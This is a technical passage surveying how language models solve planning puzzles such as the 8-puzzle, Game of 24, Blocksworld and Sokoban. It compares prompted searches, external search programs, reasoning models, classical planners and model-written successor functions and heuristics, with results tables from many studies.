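Schepanowski and Ling drew ten 8-puzzles from each of five difficulty levels and asked four models to solve all 50 without writing code. GPT-5-Thinking solved about 8% when given only the rules, 22% with three worked examples of step-by-step reasoning, and 30% when the examples showed a search guided by Manhattan distance. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved at most one puzzle with any of these prompts, and Llama 3.1 8B solved none. Both failed mostly by making illegal moves, which suggests they had lost track of the board, much as GPT-4 did in its inaccurate Visualization-of-Thought drawings.

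The researchers then allowed up to three more attempts, each starting from the last valid board of the previous one. In the most helpful version, the prompt named the mistake and gave the length of the shortest remaining solution. GPT-5-Thinking's success rate with the search-style prompt rose from 30% to 68%. Each solved puzzle took an average of 24 minutes and 75,000 tokens, and the solutions averaged 49 moves, although 21 would have been enough.

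The extra attempts also gave the model a correct state to work from, because a program supplied the right board after every failure. This seems to have been the main benefit for Gemini and GPT-5-mini, which both reached their best score, 18%, when they continued from the saved board without any explanation of the mistake. The hint about solution length came from an exact solver that could have solved the puzzle by itself.

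In the last experiment, a program supplied the board and the legal moves, and the model chose one move per call. No model solved any puzzle. GPT-5-Thinking returned to an earlier board in every run, Gemini in 92% of runs and Llama in 86%. GPT-5-mini reached the 50-move limit in 68% of its runs.

Schepanowski and Ling conclude that the models plan badly even when they don't have to track the state. But the experiment changed more than state tracking. GPT-5-Thinking solved some puzzles when it wrote a whole plan but none when it received more help, so the new procedure must also have removed something that helped it.

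One problem was that the model could not carry a plan from one call to the next. The prompt asked for only a single number. A reasoning model could still think before it answered, but its next call contained none of that thinking. If it had worked out a good 20-move plan, it could make only the first move before it had to plan again from the new board, and a slightly different plan could undo its progress.

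The prompts also listed no earlier boards. The only history they gave the model was its previous move, with an instruction not to undo it. On the 8-puzzle, the shortest loop that never undoes the previous move takes 12 moves, in which the gap goes three times around a two-by-two block. A model that looped in fewer moves must therefore have undone a move, even though the prompt had the information needed to avoid this. A model that completed a longer loop had no way to recognise the repeated board. The published results count both as loops, so they do not show how often each occurred.

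This lack of memory was decisive under the test's rules, because one repeated board ended the run. In an ordinary search with duplicate detection, a repeated board does little harm, because the program takes another move or returns to an earlier branch.

Following one path also requires much better judgement than a search does. A program that always made the move that gave the smallest Manhattan distance would get stuck on many 8-puzzles too, because a tile often has to move away from its goal position to let others pass. A* solves every solvable 8-puzzle with the same estimate because it can return to alternatives it has kept. The result therefore shows that these models could not solve the puzzle by picking isolated moves, but their choices might still be useful inside a search.

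Memory alone would probably not have been enough for GPT-5-mini. It made an average of almost 47 legal moves per puzzle but reduced the Manhattan distance by only about six. In most of its runs, it reached the move limit without repeating a board, which suggests it chose moves poorly.

In *Query-Efficient Planning with Language Models* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a simulator also supplied every state. A model that chose one action at a time, with at most 20 calls to the simulator, solved 52% of 600 Blocksworld problems. It got stuck in dead ends and cycled between states even though it was given its full history, so listing the visited states in the prompt may not prevent loops. A program that blocks repeated states is more reliable.

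When the model instead wrote a complete plan, learned where it failed and wrote a new one, it solved 78%. This supports the idea that asking for one move per call discards useful planning. The same method solved 82% of Logistics problems, compared with 4% for a depth-first tree search with exact states. However, the limit on simulator calls puts tree search at a disadvantage because it uses calls on many branches. Such a limit would make little sense for a sliding puzzle, where simulating a move takes almost no computation.

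A clearer version of the 8-puzzle test would add one thing at a time: first a list of visited boards in the prompt, then a program that removes moves leading back to them, then the model's own plan from the previous call, and finally a search that can return to earlier boards. If blocking repeated boards raised the score, memory was the problem, but if the model still made aimless moves until it ran out, the problem was its judgement.

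### Symptoms and remedies

The saved log usually helps in deciding where to begin, especially if it shows where in the answer the first illegal move occurs. *Verifiable Efficiency Limits of Innate LLM Planning in Sliding Puzzles* (2026) records this for all 8,400 answers in its tests on 4-by-4 boards. An error on the first move suggests that the model misread the board or a rule, while errors that appear only after many correct moves suggest that it gradually lost track of the state.

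| Symptom | Check | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Illegal moves | Does the score rise when a program updates the state? | Supply the exact state and a list of legal moves. If the same rule causes most errors, add an example of it to the prompt. |
| Loops | How many states in the log are repeats? | Store visited states in the program, block moves that lead back to them, and return to an earlier branch when no new move is left. |
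| Long wandering without repeats | Does the score rise with exact distances to the goal? | Rate states with a formula such as Manhattan distance or a trained network, or ask for whole plans instead of single moves. |
| Good branches dropped | Does the log contain solvable states that the judge rejected? | Keep more states and more varied ones, put low-rated states in a queue instead of deleting them, and use exact checks or a better judge. |
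| Good moves never proposed | Does the score rise when a program lists every legal move? | Take more samples, use a stronger model to propose moves, or let the program generate them. |
| Budget exhausted | Does doubling the budget raise the score? | If it does, merge duplicate states, skip unnecessary ratings and use a cheaper judge. If it doesn't, look for another fault. |
| Wrong plans returned as solutions | Does an exact verifier reject them? | Run the verifier on every finished plan and continue the search after a rejection. |

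## Search carried out inside the model's own output

A language model can write out a whole search as a single text, in which it tries a branch, notes that it fails, and returns to an earlier state to try another. This takes only one call, whereas a search program stores the tree outside the model and calls the model for one small job at a time. The model also has its failed attempts in context when it chooses the next branch. But it must choose which state to explore next, and no program corrects its record of the current state. Researchers first prompted models with examples of such searches, and later trained models on them. Reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to write long reasoning before they answer, often try and reject several answers without examples in the prompt.

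### Worked searches in the prompt

Sel, Al-Tawaha and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithm of Thoughts*, changed the worked examples in a chain-of-thought prompt. Each example in their method, Algorithm of Thoughts (AoT), shows a depth-first search with its dead ends instead of a straight path to the answer. For the numbers 4, 4 and 10, an example might read:

```
1. 4 + 4 = 8    (left: 8, 10)   18, 2, 80, 0.8
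2. 10 - 4 = 6   (left: 4, 6)    10, 2, 24 -> found it
Answer: 4 * (10 - 4) = 24
```

Each line ends with the results of combining the last two numbers. The first line contains no 24, so the search continues with a different first move. The prompt for the Game of 24 had five examples with four numbers each. Sel and colleagues based these examples on their own attempts at other puzzles, so they also show which first moves a person finds promising. The model makes no separate call to rate a state.

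They ran GPT-4 on the same 100 puzzles that Yao and colleagues had used for ToT:

| Method | Solved | Calls | Prompt tokens | Generated tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 4% | 1 | 421 | 46 |
| Tree of Thoughts, b = 5 | 69% | 109 | 13,900 | 5,500 |
| Algorithm of Thoughts | 71% | 1 | 5,450 | 998 |

At GPT-4's prices at the time, these token counts come to about 22 cents per puzzle for AoT and 75 cents for ToT. ToT's 13,900 prompt tokens are another reason to suspect that Yao and colleagues' appendix misprints this count.

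AoT's advantage in accuracy is much less certain. It amounts to two puzzles, and Yao and colleagues reported 74% for ToT, which is higher than AoT's result. On crosswords, AoT filled in 52% of the words correctly, against 46.5% listed for ToT, but Yao and colleagues reported 60% for ToT. The reduction in calls and tokens is even larger on crosswords, where AoT used two calls and about 4,800 tokens instead of more than 200 calls and 118,500 tokens.

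Some of AoT's failures occurred because it had no program around the model. On three of the 100 Game of 24 puzzles, GPT-4 found a solution but kept searching, and on four it found the right steps but wrote the final formula incorrectly. Correcting these seven by hand raised the score to 78%. GPT-4 ran out of tokens on another nine. On crosswords, about a quarter of the errors came from misreading the letters already on the board, a job the program does in ToT.

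GPT-4 usually visited fewer states than an ordinary depth-first search because it picked better first moves, so it was not simply copying the search in the examples. However, adding more failed branches to the examples made its own searches longer.

GPT-3.5 solved 3% of the puzzles with either an AoT prompt or a chain-of-thought prompt. Fine-tuning it on 900 worked searches raised its score to 63%, while fine-tuning it on 900 chains of thought raised it to only 12%. A model that cannot learn the method from a few examples in a prompt may still learn it through fine-tuning on hundreds.

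### Numbered states in AoT+

AoT examples for Blocksworld list the actions but not the position of every block. When the model goes back to an earlier point, it has to work out the layout again from the actions, and it sometimes continues from the wrong one. AoT+, which Sel, Jia and Jin (2025), in *LLMs Can Plan Only If We Tell Them*, introduced, writes out the state after each step and gives it a number. This search, adapted from the paper, begins with A on B on C, and D on E:

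```
1.      move A onto D          B on C | A on D on E
1.1     move B to the table    B | C | A on D on E
1.1.1   move C onto B          C on B | A on D on E
back to 1.
1.2     move A to the table    A | B on C | D on E
```

The model only has to copy the state printed at step 1 to continue from there. Visualization-of-Thought also writes the current state into the text, but it follows one path, so it doesn't need numbers to identify earlier branches.

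AoT+ also makes the examples easier to produce. A program joins random pieces of one successful attempt and four failed ones, then ends the example with the steps that reach the goal, so nobody has to write down how a person would search. On the Game of 24, GPT-4 solved 70% of the puzzles with these random examples, one percentage point less than with the handwritten ones.

The next table separates the two changes. The last row is for LLM-Modulo, a method in which a program checks each finished plan and sends the errors back to the model, which then tries again.

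| Method | GPT-4, Blocksworld | GPT-4, Logistics | Llama 3.1 405B, Blocksworld | Llama 3.1 405B, Logistics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 35% | 14% | 25% | 5% |
| AoT | 45% | 24% | 35% | 32% |
| AoT with random examples | 44% | 24% | 35% | 36% |
| AoT with numbered states | 84% | 80% | 80% | 77% |
| AoT+ (both changes) | 82% | 80% | 77% | 75% |
| LLM-Modulo | 82% | 70% | 34% | 30% |

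Nearly all the improvement comes from writing out the states. The random examples save the prompt writer work but do not improve the plans. On Blocksworld, the smallest Llama model, with eight billion parameters, improved only from 4% with a chain of thought to 5% with AoT+.

With GPT-4, AoT+ matched LLM-Modulo, which relies on a checking program, on Blocksworld and beat it on Logistics. AoT+ used about 2,100 tokens per Blocksworld problem, compared with LLM-Modulo's 6,500, and about 4,600 per Logistics problem, compared with 23,000. The comparison is less fair for Llama, because LLM-Modulo was tuned for GPT-4. AoT+ also far outscored Tree-Planner, which uses a program to merge 25 sampled plans into a tree and backtrack after errors. Tree-Planner solved 44% of the Blocksworld problems with GPT-4.

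These gains are much larger and more consistent than those from just asking newer models to track the state, perhaps because AoT+ demonstrates a whole search. The AoT+ tests used only models that predate the spread of reasoning models, so the gains may be smaller today. AoT+ also doesn't check the finished plan, though a designer who has a verifier could easily add that step.

### What a model learns from written searches

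Training on failed branches can teach a model to backtrack, but it can also teach the model to make the mistakes in the examples. Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues (2025) tested this in *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* with very small models, each trained on either Countdown with four numbers or hard 9-by-9 Sudoku with only about 20 of the 81 squares filled in.

For both Countdown and Sudoku, Qin and colleagues trained one model on complete depth-first searches and another only on correct solutions. At test time, the first model wrote one long search. The second wrote many independent solutions, and a puzzle counted as solved if any of them was right. Given the same amount of computation, the second model solved more Countdown puzzles, while the first solved more Sudoku puzzles.

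On Countdown, the search model learned the weaknesses of its examples, making many mistakes on puzzles where the original depth-first program had also made many. The other model solved most puzzles within ten attempts. Generating a long search also takes a lot of computation. The model processes all the earlier text for each new token, so the total work grows roughly with the square of the length.

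Sudoku may have given the opposite result because it takes many more moves to solve. Countdown with four numbers takes three moves, so starting again wastes little work. Restarting a Sudoku discards dozens of correctly filled squares that a backtracking search can keep.

Training the Countdown search model on a mixture of 32 search strategies improved it, but not enough to overtake the independent solutions. Leaving out the last step of each branch, which the model could work out without writing it down, brought it about level with them.

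Reinforcement learning substantially improved the search model, which found strategies that were not in its examples. The other model became better on its first attempt but gained less from repeated attempts. This may explain why reinforcement learning works well for models that can already backtrack. However, the Countdown and Sudoku models had only 17 million and 38 million parameters, so larger models may behave differently.

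### External and internal search with one board-game model

Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024), in *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, applied both kinds of search to the same base model. The researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, trained a 2.7-billion-parameter language model on text records of chess, Connect Four, Hex and Chess960, a form of chess with shuffled starting positions. Given a position, the model can list the legal moves, estimate the chance of winning with each, and write out the board after a move. In chess it got the new board right more than 99% of the time, even on random positions that would never occur in a real game. Wrong boards had been a major weakness of GPT-4 in the earlier puzzle experiments.

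For the external search, a program ran MCTS and called the model at each new position. The model supplied the legal moves, the resulting boards and the values, so the program needed no chess rules of its own. If the model's reply had the wrong format, the program stopped exploring that position. For Hex, an ordinary game program tracked the game state because the model had not learned to do this well enough.

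For the internal search, Schultz and colleagues fine-tuned the model on written minimax trees. Minimax assumes that each player makes their own best move, so it values a move by the position after the opponent's best reply. In one call, the model lists its best moves, writes the board after each, considers the replies, carries the resulting values back up the tree and picks a move. The user sets the tree's depth and breadth in the prompt, which controls how much computation the search uses. In one published example, the model first ranked a losing move highest but found the only winning move after looking one step further ahead.

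External search steadily improved the model's estimated chess rating. The ratings use the Elo scale, on which a player rated about 290 points above an opponent should score around 84% against them.

| Version | Estimated chess Elo |
|---|---|
| Model without search | 2,923 |
| MCTS, 100 simulations | 2,988 |
| MCTS, 500 simulations | 3,131 |
| MCTS, 2,000 simulations | 3,209 |
| Stockfish, a leading chess program, at its highest setting tested | 3,474 |

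Internal search also produced stronger play as its trees grew. The model produced a tree of the requested shape in 99.6% of 5,980 positions. The study plots external search against the number of simulations and internal search against the number of tokens, so it does not show which is stronger at equal computation. The researchers stopped the internal-search games once one side had a decisive lead, because the model sometimes moved its pieces aimlessly in won positions.

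An internal tree with breadth 4 and depth 2, the largest size tested, contains at most 1 + 4 + 16 = 21 positions. An external search with 2,000 simulations can examine up to 2,000 positions, and the program can evaluate several at once. The internal search has to fit into a single text, so the researchers left the largest trees out of the training data. But it needs only one call to the model and no controlling program.

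Both methods relied on existing game programs, such as Stockfish for chess, to label the training positions. That makes the approach hard to apply to tasks that lack a strong solver. The resulting model also handles only board games and cannot converse.

### A separate context for each branch

Tree-Structured Language Modeling (TSLM) lies between these two designs. *TSLM* (Kim, Doo and Seo, 2026) trains Llama 3 8B to list several next steps at each state and mark each as worth continuing, a dead end, or the goal. A program reads the marks and copies each promising branch into a separate text. The model then continues that branch without the unrelated ones in its context, and the program can expand many branches in parallel.

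By the definition used for ToT, TSLM is an external search with a specially trained model, though Kim and colleagues describe the search as part of the model. The program stores the tree and chooses the search order, which is breadth-first by default. The model proposes and judges all the steps of a state in one list, so it needs no separate calls for ratings.

They compared it with four other methods that used the same base model. The table leaves out one of them, reinforcement learning. Gridworld is a set of route-finding problems described in text, with training grids no larger than 10 by 10.

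| Method | Game of 24 | Gridworld, up to 10×10 | Gridworld, up to 20×20 | GSM8K mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on correct paths | 17% | 78.2% | 33.0% | 55.8% |
| Tree of Thoughts with that model | 32% | 95.0% | 42.7% | 62.3% |
| Trained to write the whole search in one text | 47% | 99.7% | 81.1% | 55.9% |
| TSLM | 100% | 100% | 91.5% | 61.6% |

TSLM could give only one answer per problem, while ToT counted as successful if any of its first 100 completed branches was right. The gap between their scores is still not a fair measure of the two kinds of search, because ToT's model was trained without any failed branches.

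The comparison with the third row is more informative, since both of those models learned from complete searches. On the Game of 24, the model that wrote the whole search in one text solved 47% of the puzzles, while the model with a separate text for each branch solved all of them. A long search in one text fills up with abandoned states that the model must ignore, and some of these searches never ended. Sinha and colleagues had similarly found that earlier errors in a model's context led to new ones. For a model of this size, much of TSLM's advantage thus seems to come from the outside program removing irrelevant text.

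On GSM8K, TSLM took less time than both ToT and the one-text search. Its accuracy rose to 67.2% when a problem counted as solved if any of several candidate answers was right, compared with 62.3% for ToT.

TSLM was also better at recognising impossible puzzles. Given 100 sets of numbers that cannot make 24, it ended without an answer on 97, while the other trained models almost always gave a false solution. Ending without an answer does not prove that a puzzle is impossible, though, because the program keeps only the first five moves the model lists at each state.

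The model trained with reinforcement learning solved only 15% of the Game of 24 puzzles and 24% of the small grids. On the grids it did far worse than the model trained on correct paths, so its results are weak evidence of what commercial reasoning models can do.

### How well reasoning models plan without a search module

In early 2025, reasoning models were still well behind conventional planning software. *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?* (Goebel and Zips, 2025) tested nine language models on 93 problems from five planning domains. OpenAI's o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking mode on did best, each solving 63.4% of the problems. Fast Downward, a widely used planner, solved all but two within its ten-minute limit. Thinking mode raised Claude's score only from 58.1% to 63.4%.

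In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, a study since extended to models from 2026, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) found very different results on harder problems. They generated 45 new tasks in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. The Blocksworld tasks had up to 477 blocks, and some plans needed more than 1,000 steps. Each model received the task in PDDL, with two solved examples from other domains and a list of common mistakes. It had no tools, and a separate program checked every plan.

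The table compares Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro with Scorpion Maidu, the best of the three conventional planners in the test. In the scrambled version, random strings replaced the names of all objects, actions and relations. Conventional planners do not use the meanings of names, so scrambling does not affect them.

| Domain (45 tasks each) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, scrambled | Scorpion Maidu |
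|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 34 | 31 | 29 |
| Childsnack (making and serving sandwiches) | 44 | 40 | 23 |
| Floortile (painting a floor) | 25 | 18 | 21 |
| Miconic (running a lift) | 36 | 35 | 45 |
| Rovers (collecting samples) | 16 | 15 | 31 |
| Sokoban | 15 | 14 | 22 |
| Spanner (collecting tools and tightening nuts) | 45 | 44 | 30 |
| Transport (delivering packages) | 30 | 34 | 33 |
| All 360 tasks | 245 | 231 | 234 |

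Gemini's lead over the planner comes from Childsnack and Spanner, where it solved 36 more tasks. It solved 25 fewer across the other six domains. Corrêa and colleagues note that the models do especially well where the same pattern of actions repeats. In Blocksworld, Gemini often put every block on the table and then built the goal stacks from the bottom, which is reliable and needs hardly any search.

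*SokoBench* (2026) contrasts Sokoban with the Tower of Hanoi, where a simple repeated pattern solves puzzles of any size. Sokoban has no such pattern. Every map is different, and moving one box can open or block the way for others. Gemini solved about two thirds as many Sokoban tasks as the planner. Gemini's high total therefore shows that it can write long, correct plans, but not that its reasoning can match a search program on puzzles that require a lot of searching.

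Memory of familiar puzzles explains little of the result. In its reasoning, Gemini often recognised Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport even with scrambled names. It never recognised the other four domains, yet it solved only seven fewer tasks in them when names were scrambled. Other models relied on names much more. With scrambled names, GPT-5 dropped from 205 solved tasks to 152, and the open model DeepSeek-R1 from 157 to 93. Gemini wrote much more reasoning on scrambled tasks and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 tokens.

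Over a few years, the number of tasks solved, out of 360, rose from none with GPT-3.5 to 20 with GPT-4.1 and 205 with GPT-5. Even newer models, including GPT 6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, solved almost all the three-block Blocksworld problems in Armony and colleagues' tests, but those problems are far too small to show whether they have caught up on Sokoban.

The conventional planners and the language models did not have equal computing resources in this comparison. Each planner had one processor core, 8 GiB of memory and at most 30 minutes per task, and usually finished within seconds when it succeeded. DeepSeek-R1 needs over 1,000 GiB of GPU memory to run. Corrêa and colleagues estimate that the language models use orders of magnitude more energy and time. A user with that much hardware could run several planners in parallel. Choosing the best of the three planners for each domain would have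 solved 253 tasks, eight more than Gemini. The test also accepted any valid plan, and conventional planners keep a clear advantage when the plan must be the shortest possible.

### Adding external search to a reasoning model

Putting a search program around a reasoning model can use a great many tokens, because the model may reason at length in every call. ToT made about 109 calls per Game of 24 puzzle. If a reasoning model wrote 5,000 tokens in each call, one puzzle would take 545,000 tokens, enough for 109 attempts at the whole puzzle. A model that succeeds on 20% of independent attempts has an 89% chance of at least one success in ten, and a program can pick out the right answer. External search is therefore worthwhile only if it does better than repeated attempts that use the same number of tokens.

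Nobody appears to have published that test for a frontier reasoning model on planning puzzles. GPT-5 did not need a tree search to solve Hamm and Ajanovic's Blocksworld problems, but an external search has more room to help on harder puzzles such as Sokoban, where reasoning models still often fail.

In *How Far are LLMs from Real Search?*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that search instructions can help a reasoning model even without an outside program. The prompt told the model to try a direct solution first, break the problem into smaller states if that failed, reject hopeless states and rank the rest. On the Game of 24, this raised the open reasoning model QwQ-32B from 62% to 70%. DeepSeek-R1 went from 85% to 95%, but this was a gain of only two puzzles in a sample of 20. Without the instructions, both models tended to generate and check one answer after another until they found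 a correct one, which Lin and colleagues considered inefficient.

SEAL, the external version, uses a program to control the same steps. The program checks each attempted solution, and it can list every possible move when the model's suggestions might leave one out. With three non-reasoning models, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B, SEAL solved 99% or 100% of the Game of 24 puzzles after visiting an average of 40 to 85 states. A non-reasoning model in a good search thus outscored a reasoning model working alone, although the exact checker and the list of moves contributed to the result. A plain depth-first program visited more states, 1,623 on average, but solved every puzzle without calling a language model.

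Herr and colleagues' LLM-First Search gives the model control over an external search. The program keeps a queue of unexplored moves, and the model decides at each step whether to continue from the current state or switch to the best alternative in the queue. This removes the exploration constant that a designer has to set in MCTS. In their tests, doubling that constant from 0.5 to 1 lowered the overall score of MCTS with GPT-4o, a summary of its win rates, from 7.20 to 5.39. They report that their method gained more than the others from switching to o3-mini, a reasoning model. But every method in the comparison used an external search, so the experiment does not show whether o3-mini would have done as well without one.

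Results for newer models also do not isolate the effect of search. *Empirical-MCTS* (2026) added a form of MCTS to Google's Gemini 3 Flash and scored 35.4% on MathArena Apex, a set of very hard competition problems, at a cost of $5.24. The larger Gemini 3 Pro scored 23.4% for $3.40, and GPT-5.2 scored 13.5% for $12.00. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual reasoning puzzles, Flash with search scored 38.3%, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro and slightly more than 38.3% for GPT-5.2. These comparisons suggest that search can make a cheaper model competitive, but the models differ, and none of the rivals was given the same budget for repeated attempts.

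*Wider or Deeper?* (2025) compares search with repeated attempts at equal budgets and reports that search consistently performed better. Ordinary MCTS fixes the number of branches at each state in advance, so it can't use a large budget to sample many different answers. The study's method, Adaptive Branching MCTS, chooses during the search whether to generate a new answer or improve an existing one. It can therefore act like repeated sampling when generating new answers works best, and like a deep search when improving existing ones does.

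Small token budgets are a particular problem for MCTS. In *Beyond Fixed Budgets*, Mahila, Maurya and colleagues (2026) ran two tree searches on mathematics problems with Llama models of three and eight billion parameters. With 3,000 tokens per problem, the MCTS method with the larger model failed to complete a single answer on 74% of the problems in MATH-500, a set of 500 problems of varying difficulty. With 10,000 tokens, it still failed on 31%. The method uses its first tokens to explore, before its estimates are good enough to guide it to an answer.

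The other method merges branches whose meanings seem similar. With 3,000 tokens, it completed an answer on 67% of the MATH-500 problems. It could not use a larger budget because it discarded so many branches that it soon had none left to explore. Even with 10,000 tokens available, it used around 2,000 on average. Neither model was a reasoning model. A reasoning model would make the first problem worse, because a few long calls could use up the whole budget.

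A larger search budget can even lower accuracy, as *Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs* (2026) found with AlphaZero-style search on GSM8K and the Game of 24. The study's remedy uses Sequential Halving, which splits a share of the budget equally among candidate moves, drops the worse half, and repeats with the rest until one remains. With this change, accuracy on GSM8K rose as the budget grew.

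## Having the model write the search program

Every method described so far runs a language model, or a network trained for the puzzle, on each new problem. A designer can instead ask a language model to write code that describes the rules, and give that code to an ordinary search program. After a handful of calls to the model, the search program can solve any number of problems of the same kind without calling it again.

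### Soundness and completeness

A planning method is sound if every plan it returns is valid, and complete if it finds a plan whenever one exists. Breadth-first search has both properties on a puzzle with finitely many states, as long as its code for the moves and the goal is correct and it has enough time and memory.

Tree of Thoughts has neither. The model writes the new states, so a mistake such as turning 4, 4 and 10 into 4 and 5 can enter the tree, and everything below it then builds on a position that no legal move can produce. An exact check of every finished plan, as in LLM-Modulo, would make the method sound by rejecting invalid plans.

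Such a check cannot make the method complete, because the search can lose a solution before it has a finished plan to check. For 4, 4 and 10, the only good first move is 10 − 4. The model may leave it out of its list, the judge may label the result "impossible", or the program may drop it because other states scored higher. If the search then finds no solution, the user can't tell whether the puzzle is impossible or the search missed a solution.

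In *Thought of Search*, Katz, Kokel and colleagues (2024) found no guarantee of either property in RAP, LATS or Algorithm of Thoughts. They also argue that code exact enough to check every move may well be able to generate the moves too, making calls to the model unnecessary.

### Two functions and a standard search

Their own method, Thought of Search, asks the model for a successor function, which lists every state one move away, and a goal test. For the Game of 24, the whole program looks like this:

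```
successors(state):                      # written by the model
    result = []
    for each pair a, b in state:
        rest = state without this a and this b
        for value in a+b, a-b, b-a, a*b, a/b, b/a:
            (skip divisions by zero)
            add rest + [value] to result
    return result

is_goal(state):                         # written by the model
    return state has one number, and it is 24

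search(start):                          # standard breadth-first search
    queue = [start], seen = {}
    while queue is not empty:
        state = first item taken from queue
        if state is in seen: continue
        add state to seen
        if is_goal(state): return the path to state
        add successors(state) to the end of queue
    return "no solution"
```

The search function works for any puzzle, and it needs no judge because it is willing to try everything.

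The published version of GPT-4's successor function keeps only the positive difference of two numbers. This leaves out legal moves but loses no solutions, because a negative number only reverses signs later on.

A person who understands both the puzzle and the code checks the functions and reports errors to the model. GPT-4 often repeated the same mistakes across attempts. For example, its code sometimes changed the original state instead of a copy. Katz and colleagues repeated the process five times for each of four tasks. The last two columns give their estimates of the calls that other methods would need for the same problems.

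| Task | Problems | Average exchanges with GPT-4 | Search time for all problems | Tree of Thoughts, calls | RAP, calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 1,362 | 2.2 | 2 to 7 seconds | 102,000 | 245,000 |
| Crosswords | 20 | 3.8 | 5.5 to 346 seconds | 5,000 | 12,000 |
| Blocksworld | 502 | 3.8 | 0.6 to 10 seconds | 201,000 | 482,000 |
| PrOntoQA (logic questions) | 4,000 | 2.6 | 2.2 to 2.5 seconds | 600,000 | 1.44 million |

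Katz and colleagues report 100% accuracy on all four tasks with all five versions of the code. GPT-4 with Tree of Thoughts had solved 74% of its 100 Game of 24 puzzles. On PrOntoQA, RAP had answered 94.2% of the questions correctly but had given a correct proof for only 78.8%. In Katz and colleagues' method, the path that the search finds is itself a proof.

The call counts for the other methods come from formulas with common settings, not from runs. The formula for Tree of Thoughts gives 75 calls per Game of 24 puzzle. Sel, Al-Tawaha and colleagues reported 109, so the estimate doesn't seem too high. At the GPT-4-Turbo prices that Katz and colleagues used, RAP would cost about $14,000 for the four sets and Tree of Thoughts about $5,900.

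The crossword comparison is unfair. Katz and colleagues gave the search ten possible answers for each clue, always including the right one, so it only had to fit words into a grid. Tree of Thoughts had to get its words from GPT-4, and finding them is most of the difficulty of a crossword.

### Tests in place of the programmer

Cao, Katz and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Thought of Search*, replaced the person who corrects the code with automatic tests. Someone still has to decide how to represent a state and supply a few examples, but this takes knowledge of the puzzle more than programming skill. Their system, AutoToS, works in four steps:

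1. The model writes the successor function and the goal test.
2. A program runs the goal test on known cases. For the Game of 24, it should accept [24] and reject [24, 1].
3. The program runs a search on a few example problems. It stops a function that takes longer than a second, checks that the successor function leaves its input unchanged, and applies a simple rule to every move. In the Game of 24, each new state must be exactly one number shorter than the last.
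4. The program compares the successor function's output with known successors and reports any that are missing.

After a failure, the model receives the state that caused it and a request to explain the mistake and correct the function. Each function gets at most ten calls. The table shows the average share of problems solved over five trials, for the first version of the code and for the version that passed all the tests.

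| Task | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 70% → 100% | 26% → 100% | 75% → 100% |
| Blocksworld | 100% → 100% | 0% → 83% | 0% → 86% |
| Crosswords | 40% → 100% | 40% → 100% | 80% → 100% |
| Sokoban | 76% → 93% | 0% → 97% | 36% → 73% |
| PrOntoQA | 100% → 100% | 49% → 100% | 100% → 100% |

The final figures leave out trials in which the code never passed, so they make the weaker models look better than they were. The number of calls stayed small, averaging 2.0 to 5.8 per task for GPT-4o and 4.8 to 10.0 for GPT-4o-mini. The Sokoban set contained just 11 problems, all easy enough for a fast planner to solve within five seconds without a heuristic. Cao and colleagues chose small problems so that a failure would indicate a problem with the code rather than a lack of computing power.

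### Heuristics written by the model

For larger puzzles, breadth-first search needs a heuristic or must be replaced. A 4-by-4 sliding puzzle has over ten trillion solvable layouts. In *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) had language models write a Python heuristic for each planning domain. The prompt contained the domain's rules in PDDL, a small and a large training problem, example heuristics for two other domains, and a list of common mistakes. The researchers sent the prompt 25 times, tested each resulting program on 99 training problems, and kept the one that solved the most.

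The planner then ran a best-first search with the chosen heuristic. It gets the legal moves and the goal from the PDDL file, so a bad heuristic can slow the search but cannot make the planner return an invalid plan.

DeepSeek-R1's heuristic for Blocksworld is simple. For every misplaced block, it adds 1, plus 2 for each block on top of it.

The test had 720 problems from eight domains, many far larger than the training problems. The largest Blocksworld problem had 488 blocks, compared with 29 in training. DeepSeek-R1's heuristics solved 373 problems. In the same Python planner, search without a heuristic solved 120 and search with FF solved 243. FF is a standard heuristic that solves a simplified version of the problem in which no action undoes anything. The best of six standard heuristics in Fast Downward, a much faster planner written in C++, solved 324. A method that learns heuristics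 from solved training problems solved 371.

The gains varied by domain. DeepSeek-R1's heuristics solved 66 Blocksworld problems, compared with FF's 24, but only 4 Floortile problems, compared with FF's 10. Many heuristics crashed on every training problem, including 8.5% of DeepSeek-R1's and 64.5% of those written by a small model distilled from it. All the experiments together cost about $7 because the user pays per domain rather than per problem.

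*Successor-Generator Planning with LLM-generated Heuristics* (2025) extends the idea to problems that are hard to express in PDDL. A programmer describes the moves and the goal in Rust, and the model writes a heuristic in the same language. The results often matched the best planners for problems with numerical quantities.

### Policies and searches that never turn back

A policy is a program that receives the current state and returns the next action without searching. *Language Models For Generalised PDDL Planning* makes such policies sound with a wrapper. The planner lists the legal actions, and if the policy's choice is not among them, the wrapper picks a random legal one. The planner returns a plan only when it reaches the goal, so every plan it returns is valid. But the policy can run forever without reaching the goal, so the method is not complete.

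The study also used model-written heuristics in a search, and chose between the two approaches in each domain based on performance on ten training problems. A heuristic can make the search incomplete by assigning an infinite distance to a solvable state, which removes that state from the search, as a mistaken "impossible" does in Tree of Thoughts. The planner therefore replaces infinite values with a large finite number.

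Pereira, Corrêa and Seipp (2026), in *Property-Guided LLM Program Synthesis for Planning*, asked for a heuristic good enough to make backtracking unnecessary. They call a heuristic "direct" if a solver that starts at the initial state and only makes moves that lower the heuristic's estimate always has another such move until it reaches the goal. With a direct heuristic, hill climbing, which repeatedly moves to a state with a lower estimate, cannot get stuck.

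A program checks this property by following the improving moves on the training problems. It stops at the first state where no move lowers the estimate. The model then receives that state and the estimates for it and its successors, which gives it much more information than a score does.

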